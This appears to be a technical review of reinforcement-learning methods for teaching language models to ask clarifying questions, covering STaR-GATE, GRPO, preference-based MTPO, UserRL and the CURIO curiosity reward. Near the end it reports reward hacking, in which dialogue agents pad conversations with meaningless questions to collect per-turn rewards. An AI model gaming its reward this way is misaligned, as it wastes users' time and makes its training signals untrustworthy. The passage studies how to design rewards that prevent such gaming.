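The ratio corrects for the fact that the new model would hold some of the stored conversations more often than the old one did, and others less often. Any positive number $z$ satisfies $z\ge 1+\ln z$. Applying this to the ratio gives

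$$V(\theta)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_0}\left[R(\tau)\log\pi_\theta(\tau)\right]+C,$$

where $C$ does not depend on the new model. The log-probability of a conversation is the sum of the log-probabilities of the assistant's messages $a_t$ and of the user's replies. Training cannot change the user's part, which leaves

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_0}\left[R(\tau)\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\right],$$

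with $h_t$ the conversation before message $a_t$. This is the SFT objective with each conversation multiplied by its reward. As Mukherjee and colleagues point out, replacing the reward with 1 for the best conversations and 0 for the rest gives STaR-GATE's selection.

The method counts as RL because it maximises a lower bound on expected reward, and as offline RL because it uses a fixed set of conversations. If every conversation had the same reward, the model would only learn to imitate the policy that produced the data. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives a similar proof for yes-or-no rewards, so fine-tuning on filtered data is also a form of offline RL. Whether a method is SFT or offline RL therefore depends less on its loss than on whether outcomes affect what the model learns.

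At the start of training, the bound equals the true expected reward. Raising it from there cannot make the model worse on average if there are enough stored conversations to represent $\pi_0$. But the bound becomes looser as the model changes, a problem that *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) also describes. A conversation that has become ten times as likely should count ten times as much, but in the bound it counts only $1+\ln 10\approx 3.3$ times as much.

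Suppose the fitness adviser asks about personality in half of the stored conversations and about occupation in the other half, with no penalty for asking. Asking about personality always earns a reward of 1. Asking about occupation earns 1 half the time, by a lucky guess, and otherwise 0. A model that fits the reward-weighted data perfectly will ask about personality 2/3 of the time, although always asking about it would be best. Training on fresh conversations from the new model would raise this to 4/5, and another round would raise it to 8/9. With a single fixed set of data, the model stays at 2/3.

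A second version of the method, SWiFt, subtracts the average reward for the task and divides by the standard deviation. Conversations that went worse than average then get negative weights, so the model learns to avoid them. With negative weights, the lower bound no longer holds, and training carries a risk that Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) analyse in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*. The model can improve its score without limit by making a bad stored conversation ever less likely, until the model breaks down. In RL on fresh conversations, the problem largely corrects itself because the model rarely generates a conversation that has become unlikely. SWiFt made only one pass through its data, which should reduce the risk.

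Mukherjee and colleagues tested both versions with a Llama 3.1 model on six datasets, each with and without written-out reasoning. SWiFt had the highest accuracy in 7 of the 12 tests. On science questions, SWiFt scored 79.9 percent with reasoning and STaR-GATE scored 69.9, but without reasoning STaR-GATE led 79.7 to 77.8. These results are of little use for judging clarifying questions, because the simulated user had no hidden information. It set a problem, told the model to think harder, then asked for a final answer.

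### Compared with learning from fresh conversations

| Method | Source of the conversations | Effect of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | Existing demonstrations | None |
| STaR-GATE | The model itself, again each round | Keeps the best of ten |
| Preferences over future turns | The model after SFT, once | Ranks pairs of first replies |
| ACT | Fixed pairs plus new replies from the current model | Ranks pairs of replies or exchanges |
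| Reward-weighted fine-tuning | An earlier policy, once | Weights each conversation |
| RL on fresh conversations | The current model throughout | Raises or lowers the probability of messages |

STaR-GATE and reward-weighted fine-tuning give every question in a conversation the same credit. If the fitness adviser asks about occupation, pets and company, and then recommends the right exercise, training reinforces all three questions equally. Over many conversations, useless questions will be reinforced less often than useful ones, but the model needs a lot of data to learn the difference. Methods that compare two replies at the same point in a conversation can assign credit more precisely. RL on fresh conversations doesn't solve the problem by itself, since it too may have only one reward for the whole conversation.

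Fresh conversations help a model learn from its own mistakes. A model trained only on other people's conversations may never have seen what follows a badly worded question, such as a confused reply from the user. *Regressing the Relative Future*, a 2024 paper on RLHF for conversations, calls this mismatch between the training conversations and the model's own "covariate shift". It traces the problem to training on histories from an earlier policy and removes it by repeatedly generating new ones. STaR-GATE also generates new conversations each round, but then discards nine out of ten, including most of the failures.

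In return, these methods are simple and stable. They run on standard fine-tuning software, and the conversations can be generated in one large batch, so the simulator doesn't have to keep up with training. Le Roux and colleagues explain that learning only from successes is stable because the objective has an upper limit, but it also keeps the model close to the policy that produced the data. The simulation can still take a lot of compute. One round of STaR-GATE simulates ten conversations for each of 12,500 pairs, or 125,000 conversations in total.

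It is still unclear how much fresh data matters. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared fine-tuning on a model's correct solutions with GRPO, an RL method that samples several attempts at a problem and rewards each relative to the group's average. The task was a kind of counting puzzle with no user. Given the same problems, GRPO was 8 to 11 percentage points more accurate. In the one setting where Chaudhry tried it, collecting new solutions from the improving model three times closed about 30 percent of the gap. The rest could come from GRPO learning from failures, from its refreshing the data 300 times, or from other differences in the set-up. Chaudhry cites earlier studies in which fine-tuning on filtered samples did nearly as well as GRPO when new samples were drawn at every iteration.

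Since the experiments of 2024, researchers have increasingly combined the two approaches or moved on to RL. CollabLLM scored replies by simulating future turns, as earlier work had, but in longer collaborations. *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) first uses SFT on simulated dialogues to teach a model the form of asking in the middle of its reasoning. It then uses GRPO with a user simulator, because the SFT stage does not train the model to judge whether a question is necessary. *When and What to Ask* (2026) collects conversations from the current policy and has a judge model reward individual turns. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) uses RL over whole conversations with simulated users who may run out of patience.

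## How does reinforcement learning over whole conversations work?

In multi-turn RL, the model holds new conversations after each update, so it keeps learning from the consequences of its current behavior. Treating a conversation as a series of decisions about a user whose type the model can't see helps explain how this training can teach it to ask clarifying questions.

### A decision process with a hidden user

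At the start, chance picks a user type $u$ from the initial belief $b_0$. At turn $t$, the state is the conversation so far, $h_t$, and the action is the assistant's next message, $a_t$. The user replies with $x_t$, whose probability $P(x_t\mid h_t,a_t,u)$ depends on the hidden type, and the new state is $h_{t+1}=(h_t,a_t,x_t)$. When the assistant gives its final answer or the turn budget runs out, the whole conversation $\tau$ gets an outcome reward. The aim is a high average,

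$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{u\sim b_0,\;\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\left[R(\tau,u)\right].$$

Each reply is evidence about the user, and Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b_{t+1}(u)=\frac{b_t(u)\,P(x_t\mid h_t,a_t,u)}{\sum_{u'}b_t(u')\,P(x_t\mid h_t,a_t,u')}.$$

For instance, the fitness adviser starts with equal probabilities that the stranger is an extrovert or an introvert, then asks whether the stranger likes company. If 90 percent of extroverts and 30 percent of introverts would say yes, a yes raises the probability of an extrovert to 0.75. A second, independent clue of the same strength raises it to 0.9.

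Research on spoken dialogue used this framework well before today's chatbots. *Model-based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Management* (2013) treats the user's intention as hidden and the speech recogniser's list of guesses as evidence. Its system stores the belief explicitly, but a language model doesn't have to. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) point out in *Zero-Shot Goal-Directed Dialogue via RL on Imagined Conversations* that a model that reads the whole conversation can infer the hidden type implicitly. Bayes' rule then describes what an ideal reasoner would conclude, while RL only rewards the model for acting on roughly the right conclusion.

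A question earns nothing by itself, so its value has to come from what follows. Let $Q^\pi(h_t,a_t)$ be the average final reward if the assistant sends $a_t$ now and follows the policy $\pi$ afterwards. For any message that doesn't end the conversation,

$$Q^\pi(h_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}_{x_t,\,a_{t+1}}\left[Q^\pi(h_{t+1},a_{t+1})\right].$$

The value of a question is therefore the average value of the assistant's next message, taken over the answers the user might give.

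Suppose a team sport suits only outdoorsy extroverts, everyone else should run alone, and each question lowers the final reward by 0.1. Recommending running at once earns 0.75 on average. If the adviser asks about extroversion first, an introvert gets the right advice, for a reward of 0.9. With an extrovert, the adviser can ask about the outdoors and earn 0.8, or recommend running without asking and earn 0.4 on average. If the adviser always asks extroverts the second question, asking about extroversion first earns an average of $(0.9+0.8)/2=0.85$, which is better than answering at once.

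But if the adviser never asks the second question, the first is worth only 0.65, and RL will train the adviser not to ask the first. The adviser does better by asking the first question only once it follows up with the second more than half the time. So the value of a question changes during training even though the users stay the same, and estimates of it from an earlier version of the model can go out of date.

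### One training step

A typical training step has four parts:

1. The training program draws a task and a hidden profile. The user simulator sees the profile, but the policy sees only the user's opening message.
2. The policy and the simulator converse until the policy gives its final answer or reaches the turn budget. They do this several times from the same starting point, and because the policy picks its words partly at random, the conversations differ.
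3. A program or a judge model compares each result with the profile and gives a score.
4. The training program raises the probability of the policy's messages in the better conversations and lowers it in the worse ones. It then discards the conversations and starts again with the updated policy.

The simulator stays fixed throughout. In *MIMESIS* (2026), as in STaR-GATE, the user's words serve only as context and do not enter the loss. The update follows the gradient

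$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\right],$$

where the advantage $A_t$ measures how much better things went than expected. As in reward-weighted fine-tuning, the probabilities of the user's replies drop out. The training program therefore needs no formula for how extroverts talk. It only needs someone, or something, to talk to.

Reinforcement learning over whole conversations requires many simulated conversations. In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) used 128 tasks per step, with eight conversations per task and up to 16 turns per conversation. They estimate that one full training run sends about 4 million requests to the user simulator, so they used an open model, Qwen3-32B, for that role. Training took about a day and a half on eight H200 processors.

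### Group-relative policy optimisation

To tell whether a conversation went better than expected, the training program needs a standard of comparison. Some RL methods train a second network to predict the reward. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics, compares several attempts at the same task instead. With $G$ conversations scored $R_1,\dots,R_G$, the advantage of conversation $i$ is

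$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

If four conversations score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Every token the assistant wrote in a conversation gets that conversation's advantage. If all four conversations score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

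To keep a single batch from changing the model too much, GRPO limits the size of each update. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a token under the new policy divided by its probability when the conversation took place. The training program maximises the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big).$$

With $\epsilon=0.2$, for example, a token in a successful conversation gains nothing further from the update once it has become 20 percent more likely.

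The four conversations with the fitness adviser might look like this, with a user who needs to run alone and no penalty for asking:

| Conversation | Score | Advantage of every message |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about company, recommends running | 1 | +1 |
| Asks about company, then about occupation, recommends running | 1 | +1 |
| Asks about occupation, recommends a team | 0 | −1 |
| Recommends a team at once | 0 | −1 |

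The question about company gets +1 both times, as it should. But the occupation question in the second conversation also gets +1, although the adviser already knew enough to answer. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, split the surplus of a conversation into three parts to show how this happens. If $V^\pi(h_t)$ is the average final reward from a given point onwards, then for any message $a_t$

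$$R-\mathbb{E}[R]=\underbrace{R-Q^\pi(h_t,a_t)}_{\text{later chance}}+\underbrace{Q^\pi(h_t,a_t)-V^\pi(h_t)}_{\text{effect of the message}}+\underbrace{V^\pi(h_t)-\mathbb{E}[R]}_{\text{earlier progress}}.$$

The second conversation has a surplus of 0.5 if we use the group's mean of 0.5 as the expected reward. If the adviser always uses the answer about company correctly, all of that surplus comes from progress made before the occupation question, which contributes nothing. With a small penalty for asking, the occupation question would be harmful but still get a positive advantage.

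As with STaR-GATE's selection, this error averages out only over many conversations. In a small sample, chance decides whether training reinforces the extra question or an immediate recommendation. Comparing only messages sent at the same point in a conversation would remove the problem, but it requires branching the conversation at every turn. *MICA* (2026), which trains models for emotional support, notes that the number of branches grows exponentially with the conversation's length. Other remedies score individual turns or add a curiosity reward for learning about the user.

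Dividing by the standard deviation can distort the choice between asking and guessing too. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the division gives extra weight to tasks on which nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail, because their scores vary little. In conversations, it can also make a small saving look as important as a large mistake. Suppose that two of the four conversations ask about company, at a penalty of 0.1, and two recommend a team at once. All four have the same hidden user:

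| Hidden user | Scores when asking | Scores when guessing | Advantage of asking | Advantage of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrovert | 0.9, 0.9 | 1, 1 | −1 | +1 |
| Introvert | 0.9, 0.9 | 0, 0 | +1 | −1 |

With equal numbers of extroverts and introverts, the advantages cancel out, and GRPO doesn't train the agent to prefer asking, even though asking earns 0.9 on average and guessing only 0.5. With 80 percent extroverts, GRPO would train the agent to guess, although asking would still earn more (0.9 against 0.8). Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation avoids this error. Asking then has an advantage of −0.05 with extroverts and +0.45 with introverts, so its average advantage is positive for both mixes of users.

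### Learning from imagined conversations

Generating new conversations at every step was expensive when Hong and colleagues did their work, so they trained on a fixed set instead. Their "imagination engine" uses GPT-3.5 to write the whole set from a description of the task, in three steps:

1. In the reasoning step, the model lists kinds of people who might need different treatment. For a travel agent, it came up with an adventurer, an indecisive traveller, a budget-conscious one, a luxury seeker and a family planner.
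2. In the imagination step, it writes a complete dialogue between an agent and one of these people. The prompt specifies in advance whether the agent succeeds or fails, and this becomes the reward, 1 or 0.
3. In the critique step, it rewrites the dialogue so that the person doesn't give everything away at once and ends up pleased or displeased, in line with the reward.

They generated 50,000 dialogues for each of two tasks and trained the far smaller GPT-2 on them. One task was to explain a reinforcement learning concept, such as "behavior cloning", to someone whose background could be anything from layman to researcher. The other was to recommend one of 18 holiday activities to a traveller with hidden tastes and circumstances.

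The training learns how valuable each step is. The state $s$ is the text so far, the action $a$ is the agent's next token, and $s'$ is the text just before the agent's following token. The reward $r$ is zero until the end, and the discount factor $\gamma$, here 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. Two functions are fitted to the set of dialogues:

$$\hat Q=\arg\min_Q\;\mathbb{E}\left[\big(r+\gamma\hat V(s')-Q(s,a)\big)^2\right],$$

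$$\hat V=\arg\min_V\;\mathbb{E}\left[\big(\max_{a'}\hat Q(s,a')-V(s)\big)^2\right].$$

When $a$ is the last token of a question, $s'$ already contains the user's answer, so the first equation passes the value of having the answer back to the question. The second equation assumes that the agent will continue as well as it can, whatever the agent in the dialogue did. In the fitness example, the question about extroversion would get credit for the good follow-up it makes possible, even if the adviser in most dialogues forgot to ask about the outdoors.

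This can also combine the good parts of different dialogues. If one agent asks a good question but then gives bad advice, and another gives good advice to someone who volunteered the same facts, the model can learn to do both things well. But the maximum can be misleading when $\hat Q$ overrates something that never occurs in the data, because the model never tries it and finds out. The algorithm that Hong and colleagues used, Implicit Language Q-Learning, guards against this by keeping its estimates pessimistic. The final agent then adjusts the probabilities of the language model $\pi_{\mathrm{LM}}$ in favour of tokens with above-average value:

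$$\hat\pi(a\mid s)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{LM}}(a\mid s)\,e^{\beta(\hat Q(s,a)-\hat V(s))}.$$

Twelve people talked to this agent and to GPT-3.5, three times each per task, without knowing which was which. GPT-3.5 was prompted to gather information about the user. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Rating | Teaching: GPT-3.5 | Teaching: RL agent | Travel: GPT-3.5 | Travel: RL agent |
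|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accomplished the task | 3.4 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Natural conversation | 2.3 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| Useful questions | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Overall satisfaction | 2.4 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 4.1 |

GPT-3.5 tended to ask its questions in a numbered list. The RL agent first asked a layman whether they had heard of machine learning, then whether they used a computer or smartphone, and based its explanation on the answers. In a larger travel test with 50 simulated users, the RL agent's first recommendation was right 44 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for GPT-3.5, and its messages were about a third as long. When conversations could run up to 15 messages in total, the RL agent eventually succeeded with 86 percent of users and GPT-3.5 with 82 percent, a difference of two users.

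These comparisons don't isolate the effect of RL, since the two agents also differed in their training data. To isolate it, Hong and colleagues trained GPT-2 to imitate either all the dialogues or only the successful ones. The second method resembles STaR-GATE's selection. They expected the methods to do about equally well in ordinary conversations, so they wrote three difficult openings per task, such as a user not understanding an explanation or objecting to a price. The same people then rated how the agents handled them.

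In the teaching task, the RL agent's questions scored 4.0, against 1.9 for the agent that imitated all conversations and 2.2 for the one that imitated only successful ones. When a user was confused, the imitation agents rephrased the explanation, whereas the RL agent asked about the user's background. In the travel task, the RL agent was far better at the task (3.8 against 1.4 and 1.6), mainly because it offered something cheaper when the user worried about money, but its questions were hardly better (2.6 against 2.5 and 2.2). So the evidence that RL improved the questions comes only from the teaching task, and from situations chosen because imitation was likely to fail.

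The imagined data also have a weakness, because GPT-3.5 wrote each dialogue with the persona and outcome already specified. A question may therefore appear in successful dialogues because GPT-3.5 associates it with good service, rather than because its answer helped. With a user simulator that replies to the agent's own questions, the outcome can at least depend on those questions.

### Learning from preferences between conversations

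A conversation is easy to score when there is one right exercise to recommend. It's harder to score the quality of a lesson, but people can often say which of two lessons was better. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares complete conversations instead of single replies, so the judge can see what each question led to.

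Ordinary RLHF turns comparisons into a reward, which assumes that all conversations can be ranked on one scale. Preferences don't always allow this. A judge may prefer lesson A to B, B to C, and C to A. Shani and colleagues instead look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time,

$$\pi^*\in\arg\max_\pi\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi'),$$

where $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the probability that the judge prefers a conversation by $\pi$ to one by $\pi'$. This is a Nash equilibrium of a game between two copies of the assistant.

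Their algorithm, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), gets there by letting the current policy compete with itself. The value of a message is the chance that the conversation it leads to will beat another complete conversation by the same policy, minus a penalty for straying from a reference model $\mu$:

$$Q(h_t,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[P(\tau\succ\tau')-\alpha\sum_{k\ge t}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\mu\big)[h_k]\;\Big|\;h_t,a\right].$$

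Here $\tau'$ is the rival conversation, KL measures how far the two models' probabilities differ at a given point, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With learning rate $\eta$, the new policy is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid h)\propto\mu(a\mid h)^{\alpha\eta}\;\pi(a\mid h)^{1-\alpha\eta}\;e^{\eta Q(h,a)}.$$

Suppose the fitness adviser asks about company half the time and otherwise guesses. Asking always leads to the right exercise, and guessing does so half the time. The judge prefers right advice to wrong and chooses at random when both conversations give right advice or both give wrong advice. Compared with a random conversation from the same adviser, one that begins with the question is preferred 62.5 percent of the time, and one that begins with a guess 37.5 percent. With $\eta=1$ and no penalty, one update raises the probability of asking from 50 to about 56 percent, whereas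 training on the preferences of raters who saw only the first reply would have lowered it.

Shani and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version with exact values, the distance to the equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of updates. The practical version approximates this by sampling two conversations for each starting prompt, using a preference model to judge which is better, and training a second network to estimate the value at each turn. A variant, MTPO-τ, uses a blend of the current policy and the reference model, which keeps the conversations more varied.

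To test it, they built an environment called Education Dialogue, in which a teacher explains a topic to a student with a hidden preference for a way of learning, such as lectures, class discussion or hands-on work. Google's Gemini wrote example lessons, and small T5 models were trained on them to play the teacher and the student. In one lesson, the teacher insists on lecturing about the periodic table to an increasingly anxious student. In another, the teacher prefers to lecture but agrees to try a discussion. Gemini then compared pairs of complete lessons, and its choices served as the preferences for training.

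The single-turn baselines compared two possible next replies by the teacher. The table shows how often Gemini judged each method's lessons better than a rival method's.

| Method | Against SFT, 770M model | Against single-turn RLHF, 770M model | Against SFT, 3B model | Against single-turn RLHF, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn RLHF | 79% | – | 71% | – |
| Multi-turn RLHF | 84% | 55% | 90% | 82% |
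| MTPO-τ | 91% | 72% | 96% | 95% |

Judging whole conversations helped in every case, and much more with the larger model. Another baseline continued each of the two replies to the end of the conversation before the judge compared them, much as Zhang and colleagues did for clarifying questions. According to a smaller judge model, multi-turn RLHF still beat RLHF trained on these comparisons 59 percent of the time, and MTPO-τ beat it 63 percent of the time. Shani and colleagues suggest that one reason is that estimates of where a reply leads become biased as the policy changes, just as the value of asking about extroversion depends on what the adviser does next.

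The experiment provides less evidence about clarifying questions. The judge is instructed to favour a clear and enthusiastic teacher who encourages participation, and to look beyond whether the student understood. A teacher could do well by being lively with everyone, without finding out how a particular student learns. Gemini supplied both the training preferences and the final verdicts, so the results show how well each method satisfies a given judge, not whether students would learn more.

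A second test used an objective measure, the sale price, with a model playing a car dealer who tried to sell as high as possible. RL with the price as its reward scored 58.4. MTPO, which was trained only on which of two conversations had gone better, scored 57.1, so training without the prices lowered the score only slightly.

### Why RL usually starts from a fine-tuned model

Like STaR-GATE's selection, GRPO can reinforce a question only if the model sometimes asks it. If SFT first raises the rate at which the adviser asks about company from 1 to 30 percent, the share of groups of eight conversations that contain the question rises from about 8 to about 94 percent. The model also has to make some use of the answer, or the conversations with the question will score no better than the others.

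Qian and colleagues tested the effect of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before reinforcement learning using UserRL, a set of eight simulated environments with a common format. The tasks include booking a trip for someone with unstated preferences, guessing what a user is thinking of, and persuading someone to change their mind. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 1,000 of the best conversations in which GPT-4o played both sides. They then trained the models with GRPO in five of the environments. Models trained without SFT started lower and soon stopped improving, while the others kept getting better. On some tasks, SFT more than doubled the final score.

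SFT and RL seem to teach different things. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) found that SFT quickly taught models to recognise when a question was needed, but improved their answers after the clarification much less. RL can target those answers because it scores the final answer. In mathematics, *DeepSeekMath* reports that RL raised the accuracy of a majority vote over several answers but not the chance that at least one of them was right. This suggests that RL mostly made good answers more frequent and did not add new abilities, which would be another reason to teach models to ask questions before RL.

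UserRL also shows why GRPO's crude equal credit is hard to improve on. Its environments give rewards at individual turns, but a question that narrows down what the user is thinking of earns nothing when the model asks it. Training collapsed when Qian and colleagues gave each turn only its own reward. On average, the best method was to give every turn equal credit, based on a score for the whole conversation that favoured early progress. To compute that score, they multiplied each turn's reward by 0.8 once for every earlier turn, so a reward at turn five counted about 0.41 times as much as one at turn one. Compared with simply adding up the rewards, this raised the 8B model's average score from 0.51 to 0.57.

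On the same measure, GPT-4o scored 0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.47, while the untrained 4B model scored 0.29 and its best trained version 0.53. Most of the small model's improvement came from environments it had trained in, such as travel booking, where its score rose from 0.14 to 0.51. Training did not include the environment closest to plain clarification, in which the model has to uncover the missing details of a vague request. Its score there rose only from 1.74 to 1.81, and the versions trained with the other three ways of assigning rewards all scored lower than the untrained model.

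## Can a model learn to find out a user's age, goals and personality in a few turns?

If the only reward comes at the end of a conversation, a useful question is rewarded no differently from a useless one until the recommendation turns out right or wrong. Wan and colleagues therefore add a reward during the conversation, based on how well a separate model predicts what kind of person the user is. They call the method CURIO (Curiosity-driven User-modeling Reward as Intrinsic Objective). The added reward is called intrinsic because it is for learning something, whereas a reward for doing the task well is extrinsic. Personalisation usually relies on a long record of a user's past behavior, but Wan and colleagues designed CURIO for new users.

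### How the curiosity reward works

CURIO adds a fourth language model, the user model, to the policy, the fixed user simulator and the reward model that scores the finished conversation. After each user reply, the user model reads the conversation so far, but not the user's profile, and assigns a probability to each user type. The training program turns these probabilities into a curiosity reward for the turn. Most versions of the reward use the true type, which the program knows because the user is simulated.

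With $r_t$ for the curiosity reward at turn $t$ and $\lambda$ for its weight, the policy learns to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R+\lambda\sum_t r_t\right].$$

The user model can be an ordinary language model prompted to do the job or a classifier trained for it. After training, the policy works without the user model.

Besides the difficulty of crediting early messages, Wan and colleagues give another reason why the outcome reward alone is not enough. When one group of users is much larger than the others, the policy can get a fairly high reward by treating everyone like the majority, which leaves little incentive to explore.

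Suppose 80 percent of the fitness adviser's users are extroverts. Recommending a team sport to everybody earns an average reward of 0.8. If the adviser starts asking about personality, at a penalty of 0.1, but still misuses one answer in five, it earns 0.7. Training on the outcome therefore makes it ask less, and it never reaches the 0.9 it could earn by using every answer correctly.

A curiosity reward can keep the adviser asking while it learns what to do with the answers. Without a question, a well-informed user model assigns the true type an average probability of $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$. After the question, this probability is 1. If the adviser also receives this improvement of 0.32 as a reward, asking is worth 1.02 in total, compared with 0.8 for not asking.

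### Exercise Recommendation

Wan and colleagues first tested CURIO on the task behind the fitness-adviser example. Each simulated user has 20 attributes, only five of which determine the right exercise strategy. The simulator also draws on a generated backstory when it answers. The adviser talks with the user for several rounds, then picks a strategy. It gets the outcome reward only if its choice matches the one that the user's profile calls for.

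An adviser can easily waste turns because there are many background attributes and only five matter. If it asked about three different ones at random, it would cover less than one of those five on average.

The model gave 54 percent of users the right strategy after SFT. Multi-turn RLHF with the outcome reward alone raised this to 68.5 percent, and CURIO raised it to 87.5 percent with the best of several versions of its curiosity reward. Choosing the best version slightly inflates CURIO's result, but the 19-point gap between the two methods is too large for this to explain much of it.

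In the first version of the paper, an agent that followed a script reached 88 percent. The figures may not be strictly comparable, but CURIO evidently came close to matching a fixed list of questions without anyone having to write one. The script's failures suggest that some remaining errors have little to do with the choice of questions. For example, the simulator may answer badly, or the adviser may draw the wrong conclusion from a good answer.

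The success rate measures asking and recommending together. In STaR-GATE, most of the improvement seems to have come from better use of what the user had said, and that could be partly true here too. Separating the two would require giving both trained models' conversations to the same recommender.

Wan and colleagues think the baseline's result was weaker because it generalised poorly. During training, it did much worse with new users than with those it had trained on. They suspect that it memorised which strategy went with which superficial details, and think CURIO instead learned how to find out about a user by asking questions that separate one type from another.

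The adviser could memorise training users from a few background details. Suppose one of them is a plumber with two cats and a bad knee, and swimming is the right recommendation because of the knee. If no other plumber in the training data has two cats, the adviser can identify this user by asking about work and pets, then recommend swimming without learning about the knee. It would get an outcome reward of 1 either way, but what it memorised wouldn't help it advise a different plumber. Even if each of the 15 background attributes had only two possible values, there would be 32,768 combinations, so a few details are often enough to single out a training user.

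A user model that relies on general knowledge would not become more confident about swimming when the user mentions cats, so the curiosity reward would be higher for asking about knees. But a classifier trained on the same few users could learn the same coincidences and reward the adviser for asking about them. The explanation is still a hypothesis. If it is right, replacing the training users' background details with random new ones should hurt the baseline's recommendations much more than CURIO's.

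### What counts as knowing the user better?

Here $u^*$ is the user's true type, $K$ is the number of types, $b_t$ is the user model's belief before turn $t$, and $b_{t+1}$ is its belief after the user's reply. Accuracy is the probability that the user model assigns to the true type, log-accuracy is the logarithm of that probability, and entropy $H$ measures the user model's uncertainty, regardless of the true type. For each measure, a plain reward compares the current belief with knowing nothing, and a differential reward compares it with the previous belief.

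| Measure | Plain reward | Differential reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | $b_{t+1}(u^*)-\frac{1}{K}$ | $b_{t+1}(u^*)-b_t(u^*)$ |
| Log-accuracy | $\log b_{t+1}(u^*)+\log K$ | $\log b_{t+1}(u^*)-\log b_t(u^*)$ |
| Entropy | $\log K-H(b_{t+1})$ | $H(b_t)-H(b_{t+1})$ |

In a conversation with four equally likely user types, the belief in the user's true type might go from 0.25 to 0.50 after the first question, stay at 0.50 after the second, and rise to 0.90 after the third, so only the first and third questions helped. If the other three types always share the remaining probability equally, the rewards are as follows, with logarithms in bits.

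| Reward | First question | Second question | Third question | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 1.15 |
| Differential accuracy | 0.25 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Plain log-accuracy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.85 | 3.85 |
| Differential log-accuracy | 1.00 | 0 | 0.85 | 1.85 |
| Plain entropy | 0.21 | 0.21 | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| Differential entropy | 0.21 | 0 | 1.16 | 1.37 |

All three plain rewards reward the useless turn because they credit the adviser again for what it already knew. The incentive grows as the adviser learns more. Once the belief has reached 0.90, every further turn of small talk earns another 0.65 in plain accuracy, so with a weight of 1, two such turns earn more than the right recommendation does. Wan and colleagues found that training with plain accuracy made conversations longer. *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO*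 (2026) describes the same kind of reward hacking in personalised dialogue more generally, with agents that repeat meaningless questions to keep a conversation going without improving it.

Subtracting a larger constant from each turn's reward would discourage small talk, but it would also penalize every question. In a task that can end at any time, adding or subtracting the same amount at every step changes how long it is worth continuing.

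Differential rewards avoid counting the same gain twice, but a single reward can still be misleading. In the earlier example, where 90 percent of extroverts and 30 percent of introverts say they like company, an introvert who says yes lowers the belief in the true type from 0.5 to 0.25. The adviser then receives a reward of −0.25, even though the question was good. The question's average reward across users and answers is about 0.19, so the adviser has to ask it many times during training before its value becomes clear.

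Accuracy and log-accuracy differ most when the probability assigned to the user's true type is small. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.02 adds only 0.01 to accuracy but one bit to log-accuracy, as much as raising it from 0.5 to 1. With many possible types, log-accuracy therefore gives far more credit for the first questions, which may only rule out half the possibilities. It also penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. A fall from 0.25 to 0.01 lowers accuracy by 0.24 and log-accuracy by about 4.6 bits.

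Log-accuracy and entropy, on the other hand, are closely related. If the user model is well calibrated, so that the types it considers 80 percent likely are the true ones 80 percent of the time, then the average log-accuracy at a belief $b$ is

$$\sum_u b(u)\log b(u)=-H(b).$$

The differential log-accuracy and differential entropy rewards then both equal the information gain on average. Training can make the user model confident and wrong, and the two averages then differ.

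### Does curiosity change which policy is best?

Adding rewards to speed up learning is called reward shaping, and it can go badly wrong. One program learning to ride a bicycle towards a goal got a reward for every bit of progress and learned to ride in small circles, since moving away again cost it nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that a certain form of shaping avoids this problem. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called the potential, and for each step from a state $s$ to a state $s'$ add

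$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The best policy stays the same. The cyclist would lose on the way out whatever it gained on the way in. They also proved a converse: any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look best, unless one knows more about the task.

CURIO's differential rewards have this form when there is no discounting, but its plain rewards do not. The state is the conversation together with the user's hidden type, and the potential is $b_t(u^*)$, its logarithm, or the negative of the entropy. Wan and colleagues cite the theorem to justify the differential rewards, arguing that these rewards leave the optimal policy unchanged and may make it easier to learn.

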